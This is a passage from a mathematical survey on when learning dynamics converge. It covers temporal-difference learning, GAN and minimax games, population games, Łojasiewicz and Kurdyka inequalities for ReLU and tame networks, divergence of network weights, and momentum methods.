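Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, extend the change of metric to a wide class of learning rules. They show that if a rule improves a scalar measure of performance over a given time window, its updates equal some symmetric positive-definite matrix times the negative gradient of a suitable loss. The result covers rules with discrete steps, random updates and losses that change with time. They also identify the matrix with the smallest possible condition number.

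This does not imply that all these rules converge as gradient descent does, because the matrix comes from the rule's own updates and its condition number can grow without limit during training. A convergence proof needs a bound on that growth as well as a Łojasiewicz inequality for the loss.

Surace and colleagues raise a related objection to theories in neuroscience that describe learning in the brain as gradient descent. The path of gradient descent depends on the metric as well as the cost function. A metric on n parameters consists of n(n + 1)/2 functions, or 500,500 for n = 1,000, so the cost function alone does little to determine the path. They cite two models of how neurons adjust their own excitability, which both use gradient descent on the same cost function. The 2007 model uses the Euclidean metric and the 2013 model uses the Fisher metric, which measures distances between probability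 distributions, so the parameters follow different paths in the two models.

If a theory fixes the metric G in advance, the claim that F is a gradient becomes testable. On a region without holes, F is a gradient in that metric exactly when the Jacobian of G(u)F(u) is symmetric everywhere. Surace and colleagues suggest choosing the metric from biological principles, such as the energy that a synapse uses to change its strength.

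## Temporal-difference learning and games, 1997–2026

When a learning rule minimises a loss, the loss is the obvious candidate for a Lyapunov function. Temporal-difference (TD) learning and the training of competing players generally do not minimise a fixed loss, so a Lyapunov proof of convergence needs another function. For linear TD learning, the squared distance to the solution works if the training data come from the right distribution. In many games, no strict Lyapunov function exists.

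### Learning a prediction from a prediction

Suppose a system jumps from state s to state s' with probability P(s, s') and yields a reward r(s) in state s. The value V(s) is the expected sum of all rewards from s onwards, where a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A linear learner describes each state by a feature vector φ(s) and predicts its value as V_w(s) = φ(s)ᵀw. After a jump from s to s', TD learning adds to the weights

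η[r(s) + γV_w(s') − V_w(s)]φ(s).

The bracket is the gap between the prediction for s and a target. The target is the reward plus the discounted prediction for s'. If the target were fixed, the update would be a gradient step on half the squared gap. But the target also depends on w, and the update leaves out the target's gradient.

Let the feature vectors be the rows of a matrix Φ, and let the diagonal matrix D contain the fraction of updates that start from each state. The average update gives the flow

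w' = b − Aw, with A = ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φ and b = ΦᵀDr.

In the notation w' = −F(w), the Jacobian of F is A. It is usually not symmetric, and then F is not a gradient.

A policy is a way of choosing actions, and it determines P. Learning is on-policy if the data come from the policy whose value the learner predicts, so that D contains the long-run frequencies of the states under P. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that A is then positive definite. Let v = Φx be the change in the predictions when the weights change by x, and let ‖v‖_D² be the average of v(s)² with the frequencies in D. Then

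xᵀAx = ‖v‖_D² − γvᵀDPv.

The vector Pv contains the expected value of v one step later. Taking expectations cannot increase the mean square, and the state one step later has the same long-run distribution, so ‖Pv‖_D ≤ ‖v‖_D. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives xᵀAx ≥ (1 − γ)‖v‖_D², which is positive for x ≠ 0 if the features are linearly independent.

The flow therefore has a single equilibrium w*, and E = ½‖w − w*‖² is a strict Lyapunov function. Since F = A∇E with a constant positive-definite A, the angle condition holds and the weights converge exponentially along a path of finite length. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also proved that the noisy rule itself converges with probability one if its steps shrink at a suitable rate.

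Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, calculated how fast E falls. With v = V_w − V_{w*}, the rate is exactly

(1 − γ)‖v‖_D² + γ‖v‖_Dir², where ‖v‖_Dir² = ½Σ D_s P(s, s')(v(s') − v(s))².

The second term measures how much the error changes from one state to the next. The gradient flow of half this quadratic function of w would reduce E at the same rate. TD learning differs from that gradient flow only by an antisymmetric matrix, which moves the weights at right angles to w − w*.

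### Three states in a cycle

Let three states follow one another in a fixed cycle, and give each state its own feature, so that A = ⅓(I − γP). With x = w − w*, ⟨x, Ax⟩ is at least (1 − γ)‖x‖²/3 and ‖Ax‖ is at most (1 + γ)‖x‖/3. The cosine of the angle between F and ∇E is therefore at least

(1 − γ)/(1 + γ),

or about 0.05 for γ = 0.9.

This bound is pessimistic. P only permutes the coordinates, so x − γPx lies at distance γ‖x‖ from x. The angle between x − γPx and x is therefore at most arcsin γ, and its cosine is at least √(1 − γ²), or about 0.44. Some errors x attain this minimum. Because the cosine is at least 0.44, the weights travel at most 1/0.44, or about 2.3, times the straight-line distance to w*.

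The eigenvalues of A are (1 − γ)/3 and (2 + γ ± i√3γ)/6. Two of them are not real, so by Bárta's result no change of metric turns this flow into a gradient flow near w*. For γ = 0.9, an error shared equally by all three states decays like e^(−t/30), while differences between the states decay about 14 times as fast. TD learning is slow when the discount factor is close to 1 because the shared error decays at a rate proportional to 1 − γ.

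Here the learner can represent every value function, so w* gives the true values. With fewer features than states, w* is generally not the best approximation. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy bound its error ‖V_{w*} − V‖_D by 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the features allow. In a footnote, they improve this factor to 1/√(1 − γ²). For γ = 0.9, the improvement reduces the factor from 10 to about 2.3.

### Data from another policy

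In off-policy learning, the data come from a different policy. The matrix D then contains the wrong frequencies for P, and A may fail to be positive definite. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, illustrate this with two states whose predicted values are w and 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. If the learner sees only jumps from the first state to the second, the flow is

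w' = 2γw − w = (2γ − 1)w,

and w grows without bound for γ > ½. With γ close to 1 and η = 0.1, a weight of 10 becomes about 11 after one jump and 12.1 after two.

A flow with a single weight is always a gradient flow, so a lack of symmetry does not cause the growth here. The weight grows because the flow descends −½(2γ − 1)w², which has no lower bound when γ > ½. On-policy data would prevent this growth because it would also include transitions out of the second state, and updates on those transitions would correct that state's inflated value.

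In their complete example, the behaviour policy, which collects the data, moves left or right with equal probability, and the policy being evaluated always moves right. The learner spends half its time in each state. It reweights its updates to correct for the difference between the two policies' actions, but not for the difference in how often they visit each state. Then A = 2.5 − 3γ, which is −0.2 for γ = 0.9, so learning diverges, and a smaller step size only slows the divergence.

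A weight penalty can stop the divergence but may leave a poor prediction. Suppose every jump in this example earns a reward of 1, so that both states have value 10. With a penalty of strength λ, the flow is

w' = 1.5 + 0.2w − λw,

which converges for λ > 0.2, to 1.5/(λ − 0.2). The weight that fits the two values best is 6, but the flow settles at 30 for λ = 0.25 and at about 1.9 for λ = 1.

Sutton and colleagues instead propose emphatic TD, which gives more weight to updates in states that the evaluated policy would visit often. In the example, the first state's weight stays at 0.5, the second's rises from 0.5 to 9.5, and A rises from −0.2 to 3.4. With rewards of 1, the flow settles at about 5.7. Sutton and colleagues prove that this reweighting makes A positive definite whenever the features are linearly independent.

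Ordinary TD also converges if the two policies are similar enough. For two states i and j, consider the ratio of the probability of jumping from i to j to that of jumping back. Let c be the largest factor by which this ratio differs between the chain that supplies the data and the chain under evaluation. Overmars, Goseling and Boucherie (2025), in *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains*, proved convergence for

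γ < 2/(c + 1).

With on-policy data, c = 1 and every γ below 1 works. The ratios may differ by up to 22% for γ = 0.9, but only by 2% for γ = 0.99. The data chain must be reversible, and every jump in the evaluated chain must have a possible return jump. The example with values w and 2w violates the second condition because the evaluated policy never returns to the first state.

### Neural networks

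For a nonlinear predictor, TD learning replaces φ(s) with the gradient of V_w(s) with respect to w, and it is not guaranteed to converge even on on-policy data. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a counterexample with three states, no rewards and a single weight. In one version, the system stays in its current state with probability ½ and otherwise moves to the next state in a cycle. The three predictions always add up to zero, so they correspond to a point in a plane. As w increases, this point moves outwards along a spiral with angle w and radius e^(εw).

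The true values are all zero, at the centre of the spiral. The target is closer to the centre than the current prediction, but it is also turned by 60° in the direction of the spiral. The weight can move the prediction only along the spiral, and the way towards the target leads forwards, and so outwards:

w' = ⅓e^(2εw)[√3γ/4 − ε(1 − γ/4)].

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bracketed expression is about 0.31, and a weight that starts at zero reaches infinity after about 48 units of time. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called their predictor "somewhat contrived" and left open whether TD learning can diverge with neural networks.

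This cannot happen if the chain is reversible. Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, proved that the average on-policy update is then exactly minus half the gradient of

γ‖V_w − V‖_Dir² + (1 − γ)‖V_w − V‖_D²

for any smooth predictor V_w. The gradient of the first term contains products of the error in one state with the derivative of the prediction in a neighbouring state. TD learning includes these products only for forward jumps, and reversibility makes the backward ones equal on average. If the network is analytic, Łojasiewicz's theorem therefore proves that every bounded trajectory of the flow converges to a point, perhaps a poor local minimum.

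Reversibility is a strong assumption because it requires that every move can be undone, and a policy that moves the agent toward a goal usually violates it. Ollivier suggests that the assumption suits navigation problems, where the agent chooses its next state directly.

For other chains, the known results assume a very wide network. Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026) note in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* that earlier work on neural TD proved either that the final weights converge or that the network learns features, but not both. They prove both for infinitely wide two-layer networks with noise of strength τ and a weight penalty of strength λ. The state of such a network is a probability distribution q over neurons.

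If the target stayed fixed, training would minimise a regularised loss with a unique minimiser T(q). Let G be the amount by which the loss at q exceeds its value at T(q). Since the target moves with q, so does T(q), but Settai and colleagues show that

dG/dt ≤ −2(ρτ − L_p)G.

Here L_p measures how strongly the moving target affects the loss. The constant ρ comes from a log-Sobolev inequality, a counterpart of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality for probability distributions. If ρτ > L_p, the gap G decays exponentially and q converges to a unique equilibrium from every suitable starting distribution.

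This condition requires strong regularisation. Because the neurons' outputs are bounded, only the penalty confines the weights far from the origin. This implies ρτ ≤ λ, so the penalty must exceed L_p. The regularisation also changes the limit that training reaches. If some distribution represents the true values exactly, the error of the limit is at most √(τK/(1 − γ)), where K measures how far that distribution is from a Gaussian with variance τ/λ.

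### From TD learning to two-player games

Gradient TD methods, another remedy for off-policy divergence, add a second weight vector y. With C = ΦᵀDΦ, one version has the flow

w' = Aᵀy, y' = b − Aw − Cy.

Here w minimises and y maximises the function yᵀ(b − Aw) − ½yᵀCy. If A is invertible and Aw* = b, the sum ½‖w − w*‖² + ½‖y‖² falls at the rate yᵀCy. The sum can stay constant only if y is always 0, which requires w = w*. LaSalle's principle then implies that the weights converge to w*, even if A is not positive definite. In the example with A = −0.2, C is 2.5 and the error eventually decays slowly, like e^(−0.016t). *R-GTD* (2026) adds regularisation to gradient TD for singular problems and bases its analysis on such minimising and maximising flows.

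Without the term −Cy, nothing would slow the motion. The simplest case is a game in which x minimises the product xy and y maximises it:

x' = −y, y' = x.

Each trajectory circles the origin at a constant distance, so no strict Lyapunov function exists. If both players instead take finite steps at the same time, with step size η, the distance from the origin grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at every step. With η = 0.1, it grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps.

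A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. A generator produces artificial data, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. Lars Mescheder, Andreas Geiger and Sebastian Nowozin showed in 2018 that circling can occur in an extremely small GAN. All real data equal 0, the generator always outputs its single weight θ, and the discriminator gives an input x the score ψx. With the usual logistic loss, the flow is

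θ' = −gψ, ψ' = gθ, where g = 1/(1 + e^(θψ)).

The factor g changes only the speed, so θ² + ψ² stays constant and the generator never settles at the correct output, 0.

Their remedy penalises the discriminator's slope at the real data. In this example, the penalty adds −κψ to ψ', with κ > 0. Then ½(θ² + ψ²) falls at the rate κψ², and both weights converge to zero by LaSalle's principle. Near the equilibrium, the slower of the two decay rates is κ/2 for κ ≤ 1, so it rises from 0.1 at κ = 0.2 to its maximum of 0.5 at κ = 1. It then falls to about 0.05 at κ = 5, because a strong penalty keeps the discriminator's slope so small that the generator's weight changes slowly.

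The energy ½(θ² + ψ²) violates the angle condition where ψ = 0, because the weights there move tangent to a circle of constant energy. The rolling ball with friction has the same problem when it reverses direction. Adding a small multiple of θψ to the energy fixes the problem near the equilibrium.

Mescheder and colleagues also proved convergence for larger GANs with this penalty, but only when the weights start close enough to an equilibrium where the generator reproduces the data. Their assumptions allow a continuum of such equilibria. The theorem does not establish whether training from a random start ever gets close enough to one.

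### The two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

Convergence from any starting point requires stronger assumptions. Let x minimise and y maximise a smooth function f(x, y). Junchi Yang, Negar Kiyavash and Niao He proposed in 2020 that f should satisfy a PL inequality for each player:

‖∇_x f‖² ≥ 2μ₁(f − min_x f) and ‖∇_y f‖² ≥ 2μ₂(max_y f − f).

They proved that the players then converge exponentially when they take turns updating with suitable step sizes. One function of this kind is x² + 3 sin²x sin²y − 4y² − 10 sin²y, which is neither convex in x nor concave in y.

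The argument is short for a flow in which y learns η times as fast as x:

x' = −∇_x f, y' = η∇_y f.

Let M(x) be the maximum of f(x, y) over y, and M* the minimum of M. Define a = M(x) − M*, the distance of x from its best guaranteed result, and b = M(x) − f(x, y), the amount that y could still gain. If the gradient of f has Lipschitz constant ℓ, the two inequalities give

d(a + b)/dt ≤ −2μ₁a − 2(ημ₂ − ℓ²/μ₂)b.

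For η > (ℓ/μ₂)², the sum a + b is therefore a Lyapunov function that decays exponentially. The speed of the weights is at most a constant times √(a + b), so their path has finite length and they converge to a point. If ℓ is ten times μ₂, the maximising player has to learn more than 100 times as fast as the minimising player for this proof to work.

The game xy fails the condition because xy has no lower bound in x when y ≠ 0. In the small GAN with the penalty, the generator's loss also has no lower bound when ψ ≠ 0, so this GAN fails the condition too, even though its flow converges. The condition is hard to justify for large networks because it requires that neither player have bad critical points against any opponent, including one with random weights.

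### Learning in populations

In a population game, many agents choose among n strategies, and x_i is the share that uses strategy i. Benaim studies rules in which agents switch from strategy i to j at a rate L_ij(x), which gives the flow x' = xL(x). If the rates stayed fixed at their current values, the shares would approach a distribution π(x). The equilibria with all shares positive are the points where x = π(x).

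The earlier theorem gives point convergence in the interior if an analytic Lyapunov function satisfies the angle condition. Benaim proves that a function E satisfies this condition if its gradient has entries s(x_i/π_i(x)) for some increasing function s with positive derivative. On any closed region where all shares are positive, ‖x'‖ and ‖∇E‖ are at most constants times ‖x − π(x)‖, and E decreases at a rate of at least a positive constant times ‖x − π(x)‖². Dividing this rate by the product of these norms gives a positive lower bound on the cosine of the angle between x' and −∇E.

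Potential games have such a function E for several common switching rules. In a potential game, the payoff of strategy i is U_i = −∂W/∂x_i for a single function W, such as a measure of congestion on a road network. Suppose agents compare their payoff with that of another strategy and switch with a probability that increases smoothly with the difference. With β as their sensitivity to payoffs, the Lyapunov function is

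E = Σx_i log x_i + βW(x),

which is analytic in the interior if W is.

Rock-paper-scissors has no such potential, because its payoff matrix is antisymmetric. Under the replicator equation,

x_i' = x_i(U_i − Σ_j x_j U_j),

strategies with above-average payoffs spread through imitation. The product x₁x₂x₃ stays constant, and every trajectory with all shares positive circles the point (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) forever unless it starts there. If agents instead switch to a best response to the current population, the shares converge to that point. The equilibrium is the same in both cases, so whether a population settles depends on its learning rule as well as on the game.

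## Piecewise-smooth losses and ReLU networks, 1998–2026

Łojasiewicz's theorem does not cover ReLU networks, because their losses have corners and so are not analytic. Kurdyka's 1998 paper replaced analyticity with tameness, a condition that allows corners but rules out infinitely many oscillations. Later work extended the inequality to functions without a gradient at every point, and then to the slopes that training software computes. The main remaining assumption is that the weights stay bounded, which is false for some common losses.

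### Tame functions

A function is tame if its graph belongs to an o-minimal structure. An o-minimal structure is a collection of sets, in spaces of every dimension, that contains all sets given by polynomial equations and inequalities. It is closed under finite unions, intersections, complements, products and projections, and its only members on the real line are finite unions of intervals and points. The sine function is not tame on the whole line, because its zeros are infinitely many isolated points. ReLU is tame, because its graph consists of two half-lines, which are given by linear equations and inequalities.

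Sums, products and compositions of functions from one o-minimal structure stay in that structure. So if a network's activation function and its loss on a single example are in the same structure, the training loss on a finite dataset is too, which makes it tame. In *SAD Neural Networks*, Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025) list the logistic function, tanh, softplus, swish, GELU and ReLU as tame activations, and squared error, binary cross-entropy and the Huber loss as tame losses. GELU needs a large structure that also contains exponentials, logarithms and antiderivatives.

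Kurdyka's inequality concerns a tame, continuously differentiable function f > 0 on a bounded region. For small values of f, there is an increasing function ψ with ψ(0) = 0 such that, up to a constant factor,

ψ'(f(u))·‖∇f(u)‖ ≥ 1.

Łojasiewicz's inequality is the case ψ(z) = z^θ/(cθ). The finite-length proof works for any such ψ and bounds the remaining path by ψ(f(u(t))).

For example, f(x) = e^(−1/x²), with f(0) = 0, is tame but too flat at 0 to satisfy the Łojasiewicz inequality with any positive exponent, since |f'| = 2f·(log(1/f))^(3/2). The function ψ(z) = 1/√(log(1/z)) works instead, because ψ(f(x)) = |x|, the remaining distance to the minimum. Under gradient flow, |x| shrinks only like 1/√(log t). The smooth loss whose gradient flow circles forever is just as flat near its circle, but it is not tame, because the sine in its formula oscillates infinitely often there.

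### Flows across corners

The usual set of generalised gradients at a corner is the Clarke subdifferential ∂f(u). It consists of the limits of gradients at points approaching u where f is differentiable, and all weighted averages of these limits. For ReLU at 0 it is the interval [0, 1]. Gradient flow then requires −u' to belong to ∂L(u) at almost every time.

In 2007, Jérôme Bolte, Aris Daniilidis and Adrian Lewis extended Łojasiewicz's inequality to a large class of nonsmooth functions by replacing ‖∇f(u)‖ with the length of the shortest element of ∂f(u). The class includes every continuous semialgebraic function, meaning one whose graph is given by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. Corners can improve the exponent. For f(x) = |x|, the slope has size 1 everywhere except at 0, so the inequality holds with θ = 1, and the flow reaches 0 at time |x(0)| and stops there.

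The finite-length proof also needs a chain rule. If L is tame and has bounded slopes on bounded regions, then for almost every t

d/dt L(u(t)) = ⟨v, u'(t)⟩ for every v in ∂L(u(t)).

Choosing v = −u' gives dL/dt = −‖u'‖². Choosing v = m, the shortest element, gives ‖u'‖² = −⟨m, u'⟩ ≤ ‖m‖·‖u'‖, so the flow moves at speed ‖m‖. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

### What backpropagation computes

Training software finds slopes by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program. At the corner of ReLU it has to pick a value, and TensorFlow uses relu'(0) = 0. Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, showed that the result then depends on how the program is written:

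| Program | Function | Derivative at 0 | Computed slope at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| relu(t) | relu(t) | none | 0 |
| relu(−t) + t | relu(t) | none | 1 |
| average of these two | relu(t) | none | ½ |
| relu(t) − relu(−t) | t | 1 | 0 |

The first three slopes lie in the Clarke subdifferential [0, 1]. The fourth, 0, is wrong because the function is t, whose slope is 1 everywhere. Gradient descent started at 0 would stay there, even though the function has no critical point. A convergence theorem about Clarke subdifferentials therefore does not describe what the software does.

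Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, had already introduced a more permissive notion of slope, called a conservative field. A conservative field D for f assigns a non-empty, closed and bounded set D(u) to each point u. D must have a closed graph, and the chain rule above must hold along every absolutely continuous curve with D in place of ∂L. In the fourth program, we can take D(0) = {0, 1} and D(t) = {1} elsewhere. The wrong slope at 0 never affects the integral of the chain rule, because a moving curve crosses 0 only at isolated times and a curve that stays at 0 has u' = 0.

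Every conservative field equals the ordinary gradient except on a set of volume zero. Conservative fields also obey exact sum and chain rules, which match the steps of backpropagation. Clarke subdifferentials generally do not obey these rules exactly. In the tame case, Bolte and Pauwels proved a Łojasiewicz-type inequality for conservative fields and showed that the corresponding flows converge.

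The limit is then a point where D(u) contains zero, which may be an artificial critical point like t = 0 in the fourth program. However, Bolte and Pauwels proved that mini-batch gradient descent from a random start avoids these artificial points with probability one.

### A convergence theorem for ReLU networks

*Existence, uniqueness, and convergence rates for gradient flows* (Eberle, Jentzen and colleagues, 2021) applied the nonsmooth Łojasiewicz inequality to networks with d inputs, one hidden layer of H ReLU units and one output. The loss is the expected squared error over inputs from a d-dimensional cube. Its generalised gradient G(u) is the limit of the gradients obtained by replacing ReLU with smooth approximations. These are chosen so that their slope at 0 tends to 0, which is the slope TensorFlow assigns to ReLU at that point.

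They assume that the target function is continuous and that both the target and the density of the inputs are piecewise polynomial, with pieces bounded by flat faces. Then every trajectory whose norm does not tend to infinity converges to a point u* with G(u*) = 0, and

‖u(t) − u*‖ ≤ C(1 + t)^(−β) and |L(u(t)) − L(u*)| ≤ C(1 + t)^(−1)

for some positive C and β.

The assumption on the target and density makes the loss semialgebraic. Integration can easily destroy this property: the integral of 1/x is a logarithm. For piecewise polynomial data it survives, because the corners of the network lie where the weights put them, at rational functions of the weights. With one unit, inputs uniform on [0, 1] and −w < b < 0, the corner is at −b/w and the average output is

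∫₀¹ relu(wx + b)dx = (w + b)²/(2w),

which is rational in w and b. Eberle and colleagues integrate over one input coordinate at a time and show that the result stays in a suitable class of functions at each step.

The loss converges at the rate 1/t for every positive exponent θ, so this rate contains no information about the network. The power β depends on θ, which nobody knows in general. The proof gives β = θ/(1 − θ) for θ ≤ 1/2, which is weaker than the power θ/(1 − 2θ) for smooth gradient flows. For θ = 1/4, the two powers are 1/3 and 1/2.

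The flow can converge to a very poor network. Suppose every hidden unit initially receives a negative input at every data point. All hidden outputs are then zero, and so is the gradient for every parameter except the output bias. The flow moves this bias to the mean of the target and leaves everything else unchanged, so the trained network outputs the same constant at every data point.

### A Lyapunov function that is not the loss

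When the target itself is a constant y, a different Lyapunov function proves that the weights stay bounded. Cheridito, Jentzen and colleagues (2021), in *A proof of convergence for gradient descent*, consider one input, uniform on [0, 1], and the network

N(x) = c + Σ v_j relu(w_j x + b_j).

Their function is

V(u) = ‖u‖² + (c − 2y)²,

where u contains all the weights and biases. Because relu(z) = z·relu'(z), we have

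Σ v_j ∂L/∂v_j = Σ (w_j ∂L/∂w_j + b_j ∂L/∂b_j) = 2∫(N − c)(N − y)dx.

The slope for the output bias is ∂L/∂c = 2∫(N − y)dx. Putting these into the derivative of V gives

dV/dt = −8∫(N − c)(N − y)dx − 8(c − y)∫(N − y)dx = −8L.

So V never increases, and since ‖u‖² ≤ V, the norm of the weights never exceeds √V(u(0)). The integral of L over all time is at most V(u(0))/8. Since L also never increases, L(u(t)) ≤ V(u(0))/(8t), and the loss tends to zero from every starting point. The term (c − 2y)² is essential because ‖u‖² alone can increase.

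The weights converge to a single point with zero loss, although Cheridito and colleagues do not claim this. V shows that the trajectories are bounded. Since a constant target and a uniform density are both polynomials, the theorem of Eberle and colleagues applies to these trajectories and uses L to show that they have finite length. V alone would not prove convergence to a point. The speed of the weights is at most a constant times √L, so the guaranteed fall of V per unit of distance is only of order √L, which tends to zero.

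For a target g(x) that is not constant, the same calculation gives

dV/dt = −8∫(N − y)(N − g)dx

for any constant y in V. This can be positive when the network's output lies between y and the target, so V is no longer a Lyapunov function.

### Losses without a minimum

For general targets, the loss may have no minimum for the weights to converge to. Let the target be a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, with inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1]. The two-unit network relu(nx) − relu(nx − 1) differs from the target only for x between 0 and 1/n, and the integral of its squared error is 1/(3n). The loss approaches zero as n grows, but no network reaches zero because a ReLU network's output is continuous. Davide Gallon, Arnulf Jentzen and Felix Lindner proved in 2022 that for suitable targets, every gradient flow of a ReLU network that starts with a low enough loss diverges.

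Kranz and colleagues found the same behaviour for smooth activations and ordinary polynomial targets. Two softplus units can approximate x², for example, because

(4/ε²)[softplus(εx) + softplus(−εx) − 2 log 2] = x² − ε²x⁴/24 + …

With ε = 0.1, the error for |x| ≤ 1 is at most about 0.0004, but the two output weights are 400. A smaller error requires larger weights, and no finite weights give x² exactly, since softplus grows only linearly. The general theorem requires a hidden layer wide enough for the target polynomial. For a target of degree 2 with one output, it requires two hidden units for one input and 56 for ten. Under this condition, the infimum of the loss is zero, no weights attain it, and every gradient flow whose loss falls below some threshold diverges to infinity.

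The threshold comes from a more general result for deep networks with continuously differentiable tame activations and losses, under a mild extra smoothness condition. Under gradient flow, the weights u either converge to a critical point or their norm tends to infinity. In the second case, the loss tends to an asymptotic critical value, which is a limit of the loss along some sequence of weights with ‖u‖ → ∞ and ‖u‖·‖∇L(u)‖ → 0. For the loss e^(−u), this value is 0. A tame function has only finitely many critical and asymptotic critical values, so once the loss is below the second-lowest of them, it can only tend to the lowest, which is the infimum. Nobody has estimated this threshold for a real network.

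In their experiments, the norm of the weights grew as the loss fell, for polynomial targets, two differential equations and the MNIST handwritten digits. The weights started at ordinary random points, and the initial loss did not need to be low. But one can't tell from a finite run whether the weights are diverging or converging to a distant point. Any divergence of a gradient flow is also slow, because the integral of ‖u'‖² is at most L(u(0)), so the weights can move at most √(t·L(u(0))) by time t.

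This problem does not arise in several common situations. The theorem about polynomials requires a sufficiently large dataset, whereas a network with more weights than data points can often fit its data exactly, on the surfaces of minima that Cooper described. Global minima also exist for ReLU networks with polynomial targets. Adding a penalty on ‖u‖² guarantees a minimum too, but it changes the loss.

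### Convergence in direction

With cross-entropy, the weights of a network that classifies all its training data correctly usually grow without limit, but their direction u/‖u‖ can still converge. Consider a linear classifier with two data points, for which the loss is approximately

L(u) = e^(−u₁) + e^(−2u₂).

Starting from zero, the flow has the solution u₁ = log(1 + t) and u₂ = ½ log(1 + 4t). Both weights grow without bound, but u₂/u₁ tends to ½. This limiting ratio maximizes the classifier's margin, which is the smaller of u₁ and 2u₂, for a given ‖u‖. The ratio converges slowly. It is still about 0.55 at t = 1,000,000, and halving the remaining error requires squaring the time.

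Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky proved in 2020 that gradient flow makes the direction of the weights converge in deep homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by a positive number s multiplies the output by a fixed power of s. Networks of ReLU units without biases have this property. The theorem assumes that the network already classifies every training example correctly, and its proof uses a version of Kurdyka's inequality for unbounded regions. Because the predicted class in a homogeneous network depends only on the direction of the weights, the classifier converges even though the weights themselves do not.

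Do, Jentzen and Kuckuck (2026), in *On the gradient conjecture at infinity*, remove homogeneity and correct classification from the assumptions. They prove that for every continuously differentiable tame function, the direction of every gradient trajectory, seen from any fixed point, traces a path of finite length. The direction therefore converges, whether or not the trajectory is bounded. The theorem applies to deep networks with continuously differentiable tame activations and losses, but not to ReLU networks. A year earlier, Kranz and colleagues had described the case of functions involving exponentials as open. For trajectories that converge to a point, the theorem extends Thom's conjecture from analytic to tame functions. For unbounded trajectories, the theorem's conclusion can fail if the function is analytic but not tame.

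Their proof has to overcome the same obstacle as Łojasiewicz's. The loss falls at a rate that contains the square of the sideways slope, while the direction turns at a rate proportional to the slope itself. When the slope is small, the fall of the loss is too small to bound the turning. Łojasiewicz replaced f with f^θ. Do and colleagues, who credit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models with extensive help, transform the loss in a way that also depends on the distance from the fixed point. They divide the possible pairs of distance and loss into finitely many regions and use a different transformation in each. The result is a bounded function Q that satisfies

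change in Q ≤ −(length of the path of directions) + (an error from changes in distance).

A separate estimate shows that the total error is finite, so the direction can turn only by a finite amount.

Without homogeneity, however, the limiting direction may contain little information about what the network has learned. In the softplus approximation of x², the output weights and bias grow like 1/ε² while the input weights shrink like ε, so the input weights are zero in the limiting direction. A network with weights in that direction outputs 0 for every input, however the weights are scaled, even though the networks in the sequence approach x².

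### Low loss in wide networks

The global Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality keeps the weights bounded, but it rules out saddles. Sourav Chatterjee's criterion of 2022 requires it only in a ball of radius r around the starting point u₀. Suppose that L ≥ 0 and that ‖∇L‖² ≥ αL there. While the flow stays in the ball, its path has length at most 2√(L(u₀)/α). If

4L(u₀) < αr²,

this length is less than r, so the flow never leaves the ball. The loss then decays at least as fast as e^(−αt), and the weights converge to a point with zero loss. The inequalities for analytic and tame functions only guarantee a critical point, which may have a high loss.

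Chaoyue Liu, Libin Zhu and Mikhail Belkin argued in 2020 that wide networks satisfy such an inequality on most, but not all, of the weight space. For squared error, α = 4s², where s is now the smallest singular value, anywhere in the ball, of DH, the matrix of partial derivatives of the errors H. In a very wide network with the usual scaling, DH changes little within a ball of fixed radius, so if its smallest singular value is positive at the initial weights, it stays positive throughout the ball.

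A wider version of the two-weight network shows the effect of width. Let m linear units have input weights a_i and output weights b_i, and let

L = (Σ a_i b_i/√m − 1)².

Here s² = (‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)/m, so in a ball of radius r around u₀, s is at least (‖u₀‖ − r)/√m. The best choice, r = ‖u₀‖/2, turns the criterion into

‖u₀‖²/(4√m) > √L(u₀).

If the weights start as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, ‖u₀‖² is close to 2m, so the left side is about √m/2. The typical initial error on the right does not grow with m. For an initial error of 2, the criterion holds once m exceeds about 16. For m = 1 the criterion is (a² + b²)/4 > |ab − 1|, which fails on the line a = −b. It must fail there because the flow from that line converges to the saddle at the origin.

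Great width is not always necessary. Chatterjee applied the criterion to deep networks of fixed width with smooth, strictly increasing activations and a suitable starting point, when the input dimension is at least the number of data points. But proving convergence to zero loss this way requires at least as many weights as there are errors in H. With fewer weights, DH has more rows than columns, so s is zero everywhere and the bound gives no positive α.

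## Momentum methods, 1998–2026

A momentum method repeats part of its previous step and adds a new gradient step:

u_{k+1} = u_k + m(u_k − u_{k−1}) − η∇L(u_k).

The momentum coefficient m is often 0.9. If each step counts as a time h = √η, and γ = (1 − m)/h, this is a discretisation of

u'' + γu' + ∇L(u) = 0,

the equation of a heavy ball that rolls over the loss landscape with friction γ. For η = 0.01 and m = 0.9, h is 0.1 and γ is 1, so ten steps make one unit of time.

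Momentum helps most in directions where the loss is nearly flat. If the curvature is 0.01 and η = 0.01, plain gradient descent takes about 10,000 steps to shrink the distance to the minimum by a factor of e. Momentum cuts this to about 990 steps with m = 0.9 and, after an initial transient, to about 110 with m = 0.98.

With the velocity v = u', the equation becomes a first-order flow in twice as many variables:

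u' = v, v' = −γv − ∇L(u).

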